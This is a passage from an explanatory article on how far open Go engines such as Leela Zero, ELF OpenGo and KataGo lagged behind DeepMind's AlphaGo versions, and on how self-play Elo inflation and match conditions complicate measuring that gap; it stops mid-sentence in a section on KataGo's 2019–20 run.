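# How far open Go engines lagged behind AlphaGo, and how to measure it

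## The AlphaGo versions and the open engines compared with them

AlphaGo is a series of computer programs that play the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built them between 2015 and 2017. In March 2016 one version beat Lee Sedol, then among the very best professionals, by four games to one. In May 2017 another won all three games against the world number one, Ke Jie, as Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported, and DeepMind withdrew the program from competition. DeepMind published papers on the method and collections of games, but not the code or the trained networks. Other developers rebuilt the method in public, mainly through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. These engines are open, meaning anyone can download and run the code and the trained network. The lag is the time from a DeepMind milestone until an open engine reached the same playing strength under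 stated conditions.

A match between AlphaGo and an open engine would settle how long open engines took to catch up, but there is no record of one. When Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced AlphaGo's retirement in *AlphaGo's next move*, they promised a final paper, began releasing 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and hoped that other developers would "pick up the baton". Kierulf (2017), in *Highest Possible Pinnacle?*, a post on the blog of the Go software SmartGo, objected that much remained untested, such as whether AlphaGo could win while giving its opponent a head start. Two years later, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, still listed the missing code and models among the obstacles to reproducing the work. Anyone who wants to compare AlphaGo with an open engine therefore has to infer its strength from the ratings, match scores, games and some hardware details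 that DeepMind published.

### How an engine chooses a move

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever occupies or surrounds more points at the end wins. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, estimates about 150 moves per game and about 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of that tree, and the AlphaGo method uses a neural network to choose which part.

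The network takes the board as input and produces a probability for each possible move and a number that estimates who is winning. The first AlphaGo versions used separate networks for these, a policy network for the moves and a value network for the estimate. Go programmers describe a network's size by its number of blocks, which are stacked groups of layers, and sometimes also by its number of filters, or channels, which measures the width of each layer. A network with more blocks is usually more accurate but slower.

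The search then builds a tree of possible continuations, and each step of the building is a playout. A playout starts from the position on the board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain. The search adds that position, the network evaluates it, and the evaluation goes back up the path to update the average for every move along the way. At each fork the playout takes the move *a* with the highest value of

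$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here *Q(a)* is the average evaluation of everything examined so far below the move, *P(a)* is the probability the network gave it, *N(a)* is the number of playouts through it so far, *N* is the total for all moves at that fork, and *c* is a constant. Suppose *c* is 1 and 100 playouts have passed the fork. Move A has a probability of 0.6, 80 playouts and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Move B has a probability of 0.1, 4 playouts and an average of 0.45, so its score is 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.65. The next playout goes to B. B's bonus shrinks as it gets more playouts, so if its average stays lower, the search returns to A. When the time or the playout budget runs out, an engine in match play makes the move with the most playouts.

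Wu (2020) calls this step a "playout" in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, DeepMind's researchers call it a "simulation", and Tian and colleagues call it a "rollout". Others count visits, which can include playouts left over from the search for the previous move. In older programs and the first AlphaGo versions, a rollout was a fast game that the program played to the end to see who would win. Leela Zero's project page uses "playouts" in that older sense when it describes a search "without Monte Carlo playouts", and the search still uses playouts in the sense above.

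The later AlphaGo versions train in a loop. The program plays games against itself, searching at every move, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner. The adjusted network then plays the next batch of games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), which introduced AlphaGo Zero, describes a gate in this loop: a new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

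### Elo, komi and handicap stones

The difference between two players' Elo ratings represents a win rate and equals 400 × log10(wins/losses). A player who wins 75 games of 100 has a ratio of 75/25 = 3, the logarithm of 3 is 0.477, and the difference is 191 points. Passing DeepMind's 55% gate takes about 35 points. A score of 100–0 gives no finite difference because the formula divides by zero, so it sets only a lower limit on the gap.

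Silver and colleagues round the rating gap for a 75% win rate to 200 points, which is close enough (200 points gives 76%). However, their methods section gives the win probability as an exponential function with a constant of 1/400, which, taken literally, gives a 62% win rate for 200 points. The base must be ten to fit the 75% they state elsewhere, and ten is the usual Elo convention.

Komi is the bonus, typically 7.5 points, that White receives for moving second. The weaker player places handicap stones before the game starts to even the chances. Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, took two handicap stones against KataGo in 2026 and won the second game, according to *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (정, 2026) in the Korean Financial News.

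### DeepMind's versions

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Its policy network learned first from about 30 million moves by strong human players and then by playing against earlier copies of itself. Dean reports that this self-play raised the policy's win rate without search from 11% to 85% against Pachi, an older open-source program. AlphaGo Fan also used a value network, a tree search and fast rollouts.

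AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, had much the same design as AlphaGo Fan but larger networks. Its value network learned from games that the full program played against itself using search, whereas AlphaGo Fan's learned from games between policy networks without search.

AlphaGo Master won 60–0 against top professionals in online games that ended in January 2017. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, also describe it as the version that beat Ke Jie. Master's design changed much more than its place in the sequence suggests. It had the single network and self-play loop of AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-built input features and rollouts. Silver and colleagues tested two of the architectural changes separately. Residual layers, which let a signal skip past a block, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added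 around 600 more. Together, these gains are about the size of the gap between Lee and Master in Silver and colleagues' ratings, although the tests didn't use Master's own network.

AlphaGo Zero learned from the rules alone, without human games. DeepMind trained two versions. The 20-block version trained for three days on 4.9 million self-play games and beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time controls of the Seoul match. The 40-block version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. A claim that an open engine "matched AlphaGo Zero" can refer to either version, so the estimated lag depends on which one is meant.

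DeepMind published these ratings in the AlphaGo Zero paper:

| Version | Elo rating | Gap to the row above | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | Beat Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 blocks) | 5,185 | 327 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

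The ratings come from a tournament played at five seconds per move, with the versions running on very different hardware. Two matches against humans tie the scale to human play. The 327-point gap at the top of the table predicts about 87 wins in 100, which is fairly close to the 89 that the 40-block Zero won in the head-to-head match, played at much longer time controls.

The 20-block Zero has no row because the paper shows its rating only on a plotted learning curve. That curve comes from games at 0.4 seconds per move, so a number read off it would not be directly comparable with the four ratings above.

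Much of an engine's rating can come from its search. In the same tournament, the 40-block network reached 3,055, a little below AlphaGo Fan, when it played its most probable move without searching. With five seconds of search it reached 5,185. It therefore makes little sense to quote a network's strength without saying how much search it used.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. It dropped the gate, so each new network went straight into self-play. DeepMind did not release it either, but it was the starting point for two of the three open engines.

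### The open engines

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had earlier written the Go program Leela, started Leela Zero in October 2017, the month in which the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared. He followed that paper closely. One of his few changes was to the network's input, to correct a slight imbalance that made the edge of the board easier to detect for Black than for White. According to Leela Zero's project page, the program would be about as strong as AlphaGo Zero if it had DeepMind's own network and similar hardware, but recomputing that network would take about 1,700 years on commodity hardware.

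Pascutto turned to volunteer computing. People with a suitable graphics card ran a small program that played self-play games and uploaded them to a central server. Training went on for years, starting with small networks and moving to larger ones of up to 40 blocks. Pascutto released the code under the GPL, a free-software licence, and anyone could download the best current network. Go programmers refer to the networks by number, so LZ130 is an early one and LZ272 a late one. Because the networks grew stronger over time, a comparison with Leela Zero means little without the network's number.

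Facebook's AI research group developed ELF OpenGo to reproduce the AlphaGo Zero results (Tian and Zitnick 2018, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*). In May 2018 it released the code and a trained 20-block network under the BSD licence, which allows almost any reuse. This first network won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. However, it is poorly suited to scientific study. Tian and colleagues call it a prototype, trained by a mixture of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures, and say that nobody can reproduce it because the code changed during training.

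Tian and colleagues trained the final network from scratch, following AlphaZero, on 2,000 graphics processors for about 16 days, and estimated that it was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. The release of February 2019 also included 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate models, according to Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019). They judged the final network "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block models, but had no DeepMind model to test it against.

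David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo. Its first serious training run lasted seven days in February 2019 and made it "just barely superhuman", according to KataGo's notes. A 19-day run in May and June 2019 made it slightly stronger than the final ELF network, and a five-month run that ended in June 2020 made it much stronger than Leela Zero. A public run with volunteers followed. The code, networks and training data are public.

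Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns from self-play without human games, but Wu changed much else. The program searches deeply on only some moves of each training game, so it finishes more games with the same computation. The network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board, so it learns more from each game than who won. It also receives some Go-specific inputs that DeepMind had deliberately left out. Wu estimates that the 19-day run took about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with about 74 for ELF. KataGo is good evidence of when the public had an engine of a given strength, but weaker evidence of how long it took to reproduce DeepMind's method, because Wu had changed part of that method.

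### What "as strong as AlphaGo" can mean

The usual estimate of the lag is one to two years. On its own, that figure doesn't specify which version of AlphaGo it refers to, although AlphaGo Lee and the 40-block AlphaGo Zero are 1,446 Elo points apart in DeepMind's table. It also doesn't specify which of the three commonly used conditions for the comparison applies.

At equal playouts, both engines search the same number of positions per move. This compares the quality of the networks without accounting for how much computation each evaluation takes. At equal time, both engines have the same number of seconds per move on their usual machines, so a faster machine counts as part of the engine. At equal hardware, both have the same machine and the same time, and a small, fast network can make up for less accurate evaluations by searching more positions.

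The choice between equal visits and equal hardware can change the verdict even between two engines that anyone can run. KataGo's notes place its 20-block network of June 2019 around LZ200, one of Leela Zero's 40-block networks, at equal visits. On the same machine, the smaller network would get through more playouts in the same time, so it should look stronger than LZ200 at equal hardware. Tian and colleagues called ELF OpenGo the strongest open-source Go program of its day, with the qualification "under equal hardware constraints". Equal hardware is harder to arrange with AlphaGo, because the Fan and Lee versions ran across many machines and Master and Zero ran on four of Google's Tensor Processing Units, chips that few users of an open engine had at home.

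## Reading self-play Elo and correcting its inflation

Leela Zero's website plotted a rating for every network the project adopted, and by 2018 the ratings were implausibly high. On the Go forum Life in 19x19, chut asked in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* why AlphaGo Master was rated about 4,700 when Leela Zero was already reaching 12,000. The plot later passed 13,400, according to a post in *Leela Zero progress thread* on the Online Go Server forum, and had reached about 15,000 by the time a user of that forum asked *How strong is leela zero actually?* The 40-block AlphaGo Zero is rated 5,185 on DeepMind's scale. If 13,400 and 5,185 were on the same scale, AlphaGo Zero would win fewer than one game in 10^20 against Leela Zero.

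Part of the discrepancy is harmless because it comes only from where each scale sets its zero, and subtracting a constant would remove it. Leela Zero's scale gives zero points to a program that plays random moves, while DeepMind tied its scale to older Go programs and to games against humans. But a point on Leela Zero's plot also represents less playing strength than a point on DeepMind's, by an amount that varies along the plot. This second difference arises because Leela Zero's ratings are self-play Elo, calculated only from games between versions of the same program.

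### Why the rating outruns the strength

Suppose a developer tests each new network only against the current one. The developer converts the win rate to an Elo difference and adds it to the current network's rating to get the new network's rating. After 100 promotions, the rating is a sum of 100 small differences, and the newest network may never have played the oldest.

With a 55% gate, each promotion adds at least about 35 points, so 100 promotions add at least about 3,500 points whether the program's true gain was 3,500, 1,000 or close to nothing. Leela Zero's plot rose at very near this minimum rate. In the figures that the user Uberdude collected in chut's thread, the project's 136th network had 10,959 points and its 172nd had 12,236. The gain was 1,277 points over 36 promotions, or 35.5 each, so the curve's rise over that stretch reflected little more than the number of promotions.

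The true gain falls short of the recorded one partly because the gate selects lucky results. When two equally strong networks play 400 games, the new one wins 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and it needs 220 to pass. Another user in the thread, jlt, put the chance of that at about 1 in 39. Training produces many candidates, so some will pass by luck. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, for example, would have sent some 700 to the evaluator, one for every 1,000 training steps. A candidate with a true edge of 10 points wins 51.4% of its games on average and passes about one time in 12. When it passes, its rating rises by at least 35 points. The unlucky matches don't appear on the curve, so the errors don't cancel out. In *LZ's progression* (2018), the user moha gave the extreme example of a program with a bug that made every network play at random, which would still have a rising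 curve.

Self-play Elo can also be inflated without luck. A network can beat its predecessor without being any better against other opponents, because networks from one run tend to share openings, habits and weaknesses. Uberdude gave an example with three networks. Network A beats B because A reads ladders well and B doesn't. A ladder is a chain of forced moves that can run diagonally across the whole board, and a single distant stone decides who wins it. B beats C because it is good at capturing races, and C beats A because it has the best judgement of the whole board. If training happened to produce B, then A, then C, then B again, the rating would rise at every step even though the last network was the same as the first.

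Wu, KataGo's author, considers ladders one of the two most noticeable ways in which strong engines break the assumptions behind Elo. He said so in the mailing-list discussion that began with *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021), which released the code of the Computer Go Server, where Go programs play one another for ratings. Engines trained without Go-specific inputs handle ladders badly, so the rating gap between engines A and B plus the gap between B and C can be far from the gap between A and C.

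The number of comparisons also affects the measured gain. Suppose network B wins 60% of its games against A, and C wins 60% against B. Each step is worth about 70 points, so the chain puts C 141 points above A, which predicts a 69% win rate. If C wins only 64% of its games against A, a developer who skips B and compares C with A directly will measure a gain of 100 points, 41 fewer than the chain gives.

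The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply along a chain of players, but the rules of Go don't guarantee this. The user dfan illustrated the problem with a game in which each player draws a random number and the higher number wins. Alice draws from 1 to 100, Bob from 51 to 150 and Carol from 101 to 200. Bob beats Alice about seven times in eight, and Carol beats Bob just as often, so multiplying the odds gives Carol a 98% chance of beating Alice. In fact she always wins. The chain underestimates the gap in this example, but we can't work out from the arithmetic alone which way a chain of Go engines will err, so we have to test it.

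### ELF OpenGo's test

Tian and colleagues tested the effect on their own training run of 1.5 million steps. They first took the network from every 25,000th step, about 60 in all, and rated each against the one before it. They then did the same with the network from every 50,000th step, about 30 in all. Finally, they played those 30 or so networks against one another in every pairing and rated them by Nash averaging.

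Nash averaging uses the full table of results to find a mixture of players that no player can beat on average, called a Nash equilibrium. Each player's rating is its average result against that mixture, with win rates converted to log-odds. In Yamashita's thread, Brian Lee illustrated this with four programs that play rock-paper-scissors. One always plays rock, one always plays paper, and two always play scissors. Rock looks strongest in an ordinary tournament because it wins two of its three matches, but only because there are two scissors programs to beat. The equilibrium mixture gives rock and paper a third each and splits the last third between the two scissors programs, so all four get the same rating.

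This means a network can beat its immediate predecessor and still get a lower rating if it has become worse against other strong networks in the run.

The two chained curves rose almost throughout, and the one with twice as many comparisons rose higher. The Nash ratings fell in places, most clearly between steps 300,000 and 400,000, a loss of strength that self-play Elo didn't show. ELF OpenGo followed AlphaZero's procedure and had no gate in this run, so the selection of lucky matches can't explain the inflation. Tian and colleagues attribute it to the other two causes, that each network had to beat only its predecessor and that comparing more pairs added more points.

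Nash averaging cannot reveal a weakness that all the networks share, such as misreading the same ladder, and here they all came from one run. Tian and colleagues therefore played the run against three fixed networks from the earlier prototype: one at about the level of an advanced amateur, one at that of a typical professional, and the finished prototype. The new run matched the finished prototype after about a million steps and won 60% of its games against it at the end of training, an advantage of 70 Elo points. Even against fixed opponents, strength varied considerably from one network to the next. The final network they released was about 150 points stronger than the finished prototype and came from step 1.29 million, so on these figures the program got weaker over the last 200,000 steps or so.

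### Leela Zero's curve

Leela Zero's volunteers found this inflation in their own project. Between 22 April and 14 May 2018 the project promoted 11 networks in a row. In *LZ's progression*, the user Vargo multiplied the odds from the 11 promotion matches and predicted that the newest network would win about 93% of its games against the one from before the series. He then played 100 games between them at 3,201 visits per move, and the newest network won 78. The promotion matches implied a gap of about 456 Elo points, but the direct match gave 220. Luck in a 100-game match can't account for the difference, since the plausible range around 78 wins is about 69 to 85, below the predicted 93.

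A stranger demonstration came from ELF OpenGo. The Leela Zero project repeatedly played ELF's first public network, the prototype, against its own current network in order to place ELF on the plot. ELF's rating was the current network's rating plus the difference that the match implied. The ELF network was a fixed file that could not get stronger, but its rating rose by almost 1,200 points in under four months:

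| Leela Zero network | Its rating on the plot | ELF's win rate against it | ELF's resulting rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| About no. 130, early May 2018 | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| No. 136, May | 10,959 | 94% | 11,444 |
| No. 141, May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| No. 157, July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 11,974 |
| No. 159, July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| No. 172, August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

Because ELF's strength did not change, Leela Zero's real progress is how much it closed the gap between them. The gap shrank from 468 points in early May to 236 at the end of July, a gain of 232 points, while Leela Zero's own plot rose by 1,114. Uberdude estimated from this, in chut's thread, that the plot was inflated by a factor of about five. The August result gives nearly the same ratio, with a real gain of 322 points compared with 1,506 on the plot.

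Between about no. 130 and no. 136 the plotted rating rose by 229 points, but ELF's win rate didn't fall. No. 159 had a higher rating than no. 157 but lost to ELF more often. The project had just moved from 15-block to 20-block networks, and the early 20-block networks did worse against ELF than the best 15-block ones.

Dividing the plot's Elo by five is unreliable because the factor isn't stable. Vargo's match gives a factor of about two for a period that overlaps with the ELF matches. One likely reason is that his match was between two Leela Zero networks, so it removed the accumulated luck but still counted any gains that worked only against Leela Zero's own family. Between early May 2018 and the 13,400 mark, the plot rose by 2,670 points. That is a real gain of about 530 points with a factor of five, or over 1,300 with a factor of two. The difference is more than twice the gap between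 AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

In *Leela Zero progress thread*, the user mark5000 tried to avoid the ratings. Leela Zero had played 11.4 million self-play games by then, using more or less AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, so he looked up 11.4 on the horizontal axis of DeepMind's learning curve and concluded that Leela Zero was probably near AlphaGo Master. Another user asked whether that axis showed days. It does, and the curve covers the 40 days of the 40-block run. AlphaGo Zero played about 0.7 million games a day, so 11.4 on the axis corresponds to roughly 8 million games, and 11.4 million games to roughly day 16.

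The method still fails after the axis is corrected, because the amount a network learns per self-play game varies. ELF OpenGo needed about four times as many games as DeepMind did for a 20-block network of arguably similar strength. Leela Zero had also played many of its games with much smaller networks, and its training data included games that ELF had played. mark5000's placement may still be about right, and a reply in *How strong is leela zero actually?* gives the same level, but the game count doesn't support it.

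### How DeepMind built its scale

Silver and colleagues wrote in their methods section that without results against humans, AlphaGo's ratings would be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". To guard against this, they kept AlphaGo Fan and three older programs, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GNU Go, at the ratings they had in DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo paper. They also added the results of AlphaGo Fan's match with Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match with Lee Sedol to those of the five-second tournament. A program called BayesElo then calculated the ratings that best fit all the results, so no version's rating depended only on its predecessor.

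DeepMind used a similar safeguard for the learning curves. It calculated them from games between successive versions in training, but also played those versions against baseline programs with fixed ratings. Leela Zero's plot did not include games against such programs.

The safeguards are weaker at the top of the scale than at the bottom. The human results that Silver and colleagues list stop at AlphaGo Lee, whose 4–1 score against Lee Sedol implies a 241-point lead, based on only five games. Above that, the scale rests on games between DeepMind's own programs. No player in the published tournament had a rating between AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 and AlphaGo Master's 4,858. Taken literally, that gap means AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 630 against Master, and measuring such a rate well would take thousands of games.

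lightvector, in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, discusses a gap of almost this size (lightvector is Wu's forum name). A lead of 1,150 points, he writes, doesn't mean that the stronger player has been measured to win 750 games for each loss. It means that the player wins 3:1 against players who win 3:1 against others, and so on for six steps down to the weaker one. KataGo's ratings have networks at each of those steps. DeepMind's tournament had none between Lee and Master, which leaves the 1,119 points as the least certain figure in its table for anyone estimating the lag. The 20-block Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee doesn't help much either, since a perfect score over 100 games is unsurprising for any gap above about 600 points.

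Zero's 89–11 win over Master provides a separate check on the gap between their ratings, because the methods section doesn't list the match among the inputs to the ratings. The score implies a gap of 400 × log10(89/11), or 363 points, and the scale gives 327. These figures are consistent, since an 89–11 score over 100 games is compatible with a gap of anything from about 255 to 470 points. The longer thinking time in the match could also explain some of the difference. But the two programs were close relatives, and the match tests only the top 327 points of the scale. It doesn't test the much larger gap below Master or show how either program would fare against an engine from a different family.

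DeepMind published the rating of the 20-block AlphaGo Zero only as a curve. In *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, a forum user measured DeepMind's graphs and got about 4,884 for this network and about 4,980 for AlphaZero, but warned that match conditions differ between papers. The first estimate would put the 20-block network, which trained for three days, 26 points above Master. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty of reading a graph, let alone of comparing ratings from different conditions.

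### Correcting an engine's own curve

To correct an inflated curve, a tester can discard the ratings, keep the networks and play new games. The tester plays networks from widely separated points in the run against each other and against engines from other families, all under the same conditions, then fits new ratings to all the results at once, as DeepMind did. Using widely separated networks avoids the many small steps between them, and playing outside engines shows which gains hold only within the family.

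The user xela did this on a home computer in *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines* (2018). The late September list covered 1,310 games at five minutes per player between 50 engines and configurations. These included several Leela Zero networks, ELF's, the older engines Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go, and an engine called Ray that could load Leela Zero's networks. xela fitted the results with BayesElo and set GNU Go at 1,500.

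Leela Zero's networks no. 141 and no. 157 make a clean comparison because both have 15 blocks and so run at the same speed. The project's plot puts no. 157 ahead by 621 points. In xela's list the lead is 154 points at five minutes per player and 256 at one minute, and the matches against ELF give 207. The plot therefore inflated the gap by a factor of between two and a half and four. The three lower estimates agree about as closely as one could expect, given that the error bounds in xela's five-minute list are around 100 points for each network. Wu later re-rated Leela Zero networks on a larger scale, with KataGo in the pool.

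xela's early results also show what happens when a pool has gaps. In the first list, some error bounds at the top came out negative, which makes no sense as a margin of error. xela's explanation was that BayesElo could tell that the ELF network was much stronger than the rest but had too few informative results to say by how much. The cure was more games between strong engines, including games in which Ray played against itself with two different networks. A result of 20–0 carries little information, and most of a tester's games should go to pairings in which both sides win some.

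Opponents also need to stay in the pool. In 2021 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, connected a version of it to the Computer Go Server with the same network and hardware as a version from three years earlier. He reported in Yamashita's thread that its rating was about 450 points lower. He thought the cause might be that the older programs linking the weak engines to the strong ones had left. Yamashita had seen a similar effect in professional shogi, where women mostly play other women. Ichiyo Shimizu, the strongest woman in his calculation, was rated 1,578 with all her games and 1,286 without those against women.

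Openings are another source of error. Wu described a corner sequence called the flying dagger, which turns up in perhaps 30% of games between some pairs of engines. Some engines have a blind spot in it and start those games at a disadvantage, so the result of a match from the empty board can mostly reflect how the engines play that one opening. He suggested starting from a large sample of positions from around move 20 of professional games, and playing each position twice with colours reversed. He expected this to fix most of the opening problem but not the problem with ladders, and he thought a variety of long-running opponents mattered more.

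KataGo's public training run corrects for Elo inflation continuously. Volunteers run separate rating games, including games between very old networks, and the site recalculates the whole curve. KataGo's statistics list about 1.28 million rating games and 59.7 million training games. Because the whole curve is recalculated, old ratings can change. lightvector explains that if new games between weak early networks show that a stretch of the curve was worth 2,000 points instead of 2,050, every later network's rating drops by 50 points, though the networks themselves haven't changed. He advises trusting only the differences between networks within about 300 points of each other.

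That advice applies even when both scales set random play at zero. The strongest reliably rated network in KataGo's public run was at one point rated about 13,227, below the 13,400 on Leela Zero's plot, although KataGo was by then much stronger than Leela Zero.

A refitted curve still isn't on DeepMind's scale, although its numbers can look as if they were. The ELF network has 4,556 points in xela's five-minute list, which seems to put it about 300 points below AlphaGo Master. In the one-minute list it has 3,594, below AlphaGo Lee. ELF's rating differs because GNU Go is at 1,500 in both lists and the strong engines gained far more from the extra time than it did. Only public programs that DeepMind also used, such as Pachi and GNU Go, could link such a list to DeepMind's scale, and they are too weak. Pachi is about 2,400 points below ELF at five minutes per player, so it would win roughly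 one game in a million.

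## Linking engines through matches

Pachi and GNU Go are too weak to link a list of modern engines to DeepMind's scale, so the link has to come from a strong engine. Careful testers have used matches between public engines to measure their order and the gaps in strength between them fairly well. Placing the whole list on DeepMind's scale then requires only the gap between one of these engines and one version of AlphaGo, but nobody is known to have measured that gap in a game.

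### What one match can measure

The precision of a match depends on how many games the engines play and on how close the score is. If one side wins a share *p* of *n* games, the Elo difference calculated from the score has an error, at the usual 95% level, of about

$$\pm\,\frac{347}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the engines are equally strong and shrinks towards zero as the score becomes one-sided. A 60% score over 400 games has an error of about 35 Elo points, and a 98% score needs about 4,900 games for the same precision.

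Tian and colleagues played a one-sided match between ELF OpenGo's prototype and Leela Zero's 15-block network of 25 April 2018, with 50 seconds per move for each side. The prototype won 980 games and lost 18, a difference of 694 points, which they round to 700. Even with almost 1,000 games, the error is about 83 points, because the estimated gap depends almost entirely on the 18 losses.

In *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, Uberdude first relayed the score as 200–0. Facebook then found that a flaw in its setup had given Leela Zero less time than intended, and a rerun with 50 seconds for each side ended 198–2. The correction hardly mattered with a gap this large, but in a close match the same mistake could have put the wrong engine ahead.

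The Leela Zero project measured nearly the same gap in a match in early May 2018 and put ELF's prototype 468 points ahead instead of 694. Leela Zero's network was slightly newer by then, and the project ran both networks in its own search program. Volunteers had to convert ELF's network to Leela Zero's file format, and the first converted file played so badly that they cancelled that file's match. Choosing either figure without checking the match conditions can introduce an error of more than 200 points before any comparison with AlphaGo.

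### KataGo's pool of games

Wu avoided one-sided matches by testing KataGo against a large pool of opponents. The pool held roughly every fifth Leela Zero network from LZ30 to LZ225, about 40 in all, together with ELF's final network and KataGo versions from throughout its run. Each pair of Leela Zero networks fewer than 35 versions apart played about 45 games, so a typical network met the six sampled before it and the six after it. These games made up about 10,000 of the 43,000 in the final set. Playing 45 games measures the rating gap between two networks only to within about 100 points, but Wu fitted all the results together, so each rating drew on many pairings.

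Wu's software used the results so far to choose the next opponents. It kept estimating the chance *p* that a given KataGo version would beat each Leela Zero network, and it picked opponents with a frequency proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), the same product that determines the error of a match. This product is 0.25 for an even game and 0.02 for a game with a 98% favourite, so the software scheduled about 13 even games for each lopsided one. The lopsided games help to show whether a gap measured through intermediate networks also holds in direct play.

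All games used 1,600 visits per move, a komi of 7.5 and the same scoring rules. Several other choices affected what the ratings mean.

Two engines that always play their top move can repeat the same game many times, so 45 games may provide much less information than 45 distinct games would. Wu made both programs choose some early moves at random, using a setting called temperature. At a temperature *T*, the probability of choosing a move is proportional to its number of playouts raised to the power 1/*T*. Leela Zero used 0.2 for the first 20 turns, so its playout counts were raised to the fifth power. A move with 80% as many playouts as the top move was then chosen about a third as often, and a move with half as many about 3% as often. KataGo's temperature started at 0.3 and halved every 30 turns.

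Wu ran ELF's network inside Leela Zero's search program, which is compatible with it, so the difference between ELF's and Leela Zero's ratings comes from the networks alone. KataGo still used its own search. Wu had both Leela Zero's program and KataGo choose their final move by a rule that favours moves whose evaluation is both high and well established, which is more cautious than choosing by playout count. ELF's network inside Leela Zero's program is in effect a different player from ELF as Facebook released it, and KataGo's notes call it "LZ-ELFv2".

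The programs searched with a single thread. When several threads search at once, each picks positions without the results of searches the others haven't finished, so 1,600 playouts on 16 threads usually produce weaker play than 1,600 on one. Using a single thread makes an equal-playout comparison fairer, but the results are a poor guide to how the engines perform at full speed.

The programs resigned when they estimated their chance of winning at below 2%. Resignation saves time in lost games, but an engine that misjudges a position can resign a game it would have won. In ELF's training, Tian and colleagues set the threshold so that about 5% of resignations were mistaken. That error rate is tolerable in training but could distort a match between engines of similar strength.

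### Biases in volunteer tests

Matches run on many volunteers' computers raise another problem, because games finish at different times. Tian and colleagues describe a server that asks for 1,000 games and calculates the win rate from the first 400 to finish, which gives too much weight to short games.

The effect appeared in the Leela Zero project's test of ELF's final network. During the match, forum users noticed that ELF was losing badly to LZ204, a 40-block Leela Zero network. Uberdude pointed out in *Elf OpenGo paper released* that ELF loses quickly when it blunders a ladder, while its wins tend to take longer, so early totals understate its strength. Two games also looked wrong, probably because a volunteer had misconfigured the program. Without them, ELF won 34 games and lost 60, which puts LZ204 about 99 Elo points ahead, with an error of about 75.

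That match gave both sides 1,600 visits. Uberdude said LZ204 probably needed more than twice as long as ELF's 20-block network for the same number of visits. With equal time, ELF could have searched at least twice as many positions. According to Tian and colleagues, that adds about 200 points, so ELF might well have come out ahead. ELF's earlier prototype had won 33.5% of its games against LZ200 at equal visits, which made it 119 points weaker. Judged by these two matches, ELF's final network improved on the prototype by about 20 points plus whatever Leela Zero gained between LZ200 and LZ204. Tian and colleagues put the improvement at 150 points.

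### KataGo against ELF on one machine

Wu also tested KataGo's 20-block network of June 2019 directly against ELF's final network, this time with ELF running in Facebook's own program. Both ran on a single V100, a data-centre graphics card, and played 400 games under each of three settings:

| Setting | KataGo's wins out of 400 | KataGo's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 playouts per move, no batching | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
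| 9 seconds per move, ELF in batches of 16 | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds per move, ELF in batches of 32 | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

A batch is a group of positions that the graphics card evaluates together. Larger batches take less time per position, but the search has to fill the batch before it gets the value of any position in it. At 9 seconds per move, ELF made about 16,000 playouts, ten times as many as in the first match.

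The three leads differ by less than their errors, so they don't show that KataGo gains from longer thinking or that ELF suffers from larger batches. All three are clearly above zero, so KataGo was somewhat stronger than ELF on that machine, at both low and high playouts. Wu's pool and the Leela Zero project's match put KataGo's June 2019 network near LZ200 at equal visits, and LZ204 about 99 points above ELF. KataGo should therefore be a little less than 100 points above ELF, as it was here.

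The order is less certain on other machines. In the Life in 19x19 thread *A new run of KataGo released*, the user splee99 reported a game at 20 seconds per move in which ELF led KataGo throughout. lightvector replied that KataGo's default settings used few resources and that differences in hardware and configuration could change an engine's speed by a factor of two. He wrote that this factor is "easily more than 100 Elo", which is more than the lead Wu had measured on the V100. He expected ELF to be a little better than KataGo's slower version for other graphics cards.

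### KataGo's run of 2019–20

The next link is the biggest one. KataGo's training run from December 2019 to June 2020 ended more than 700 points above the network of June 2019, according to KataGo's notes. The notes also list ratings for individual networks, from a few tens of thousands of games at 1,200 visits per move, and the gain depends on which networks the estimator compares:

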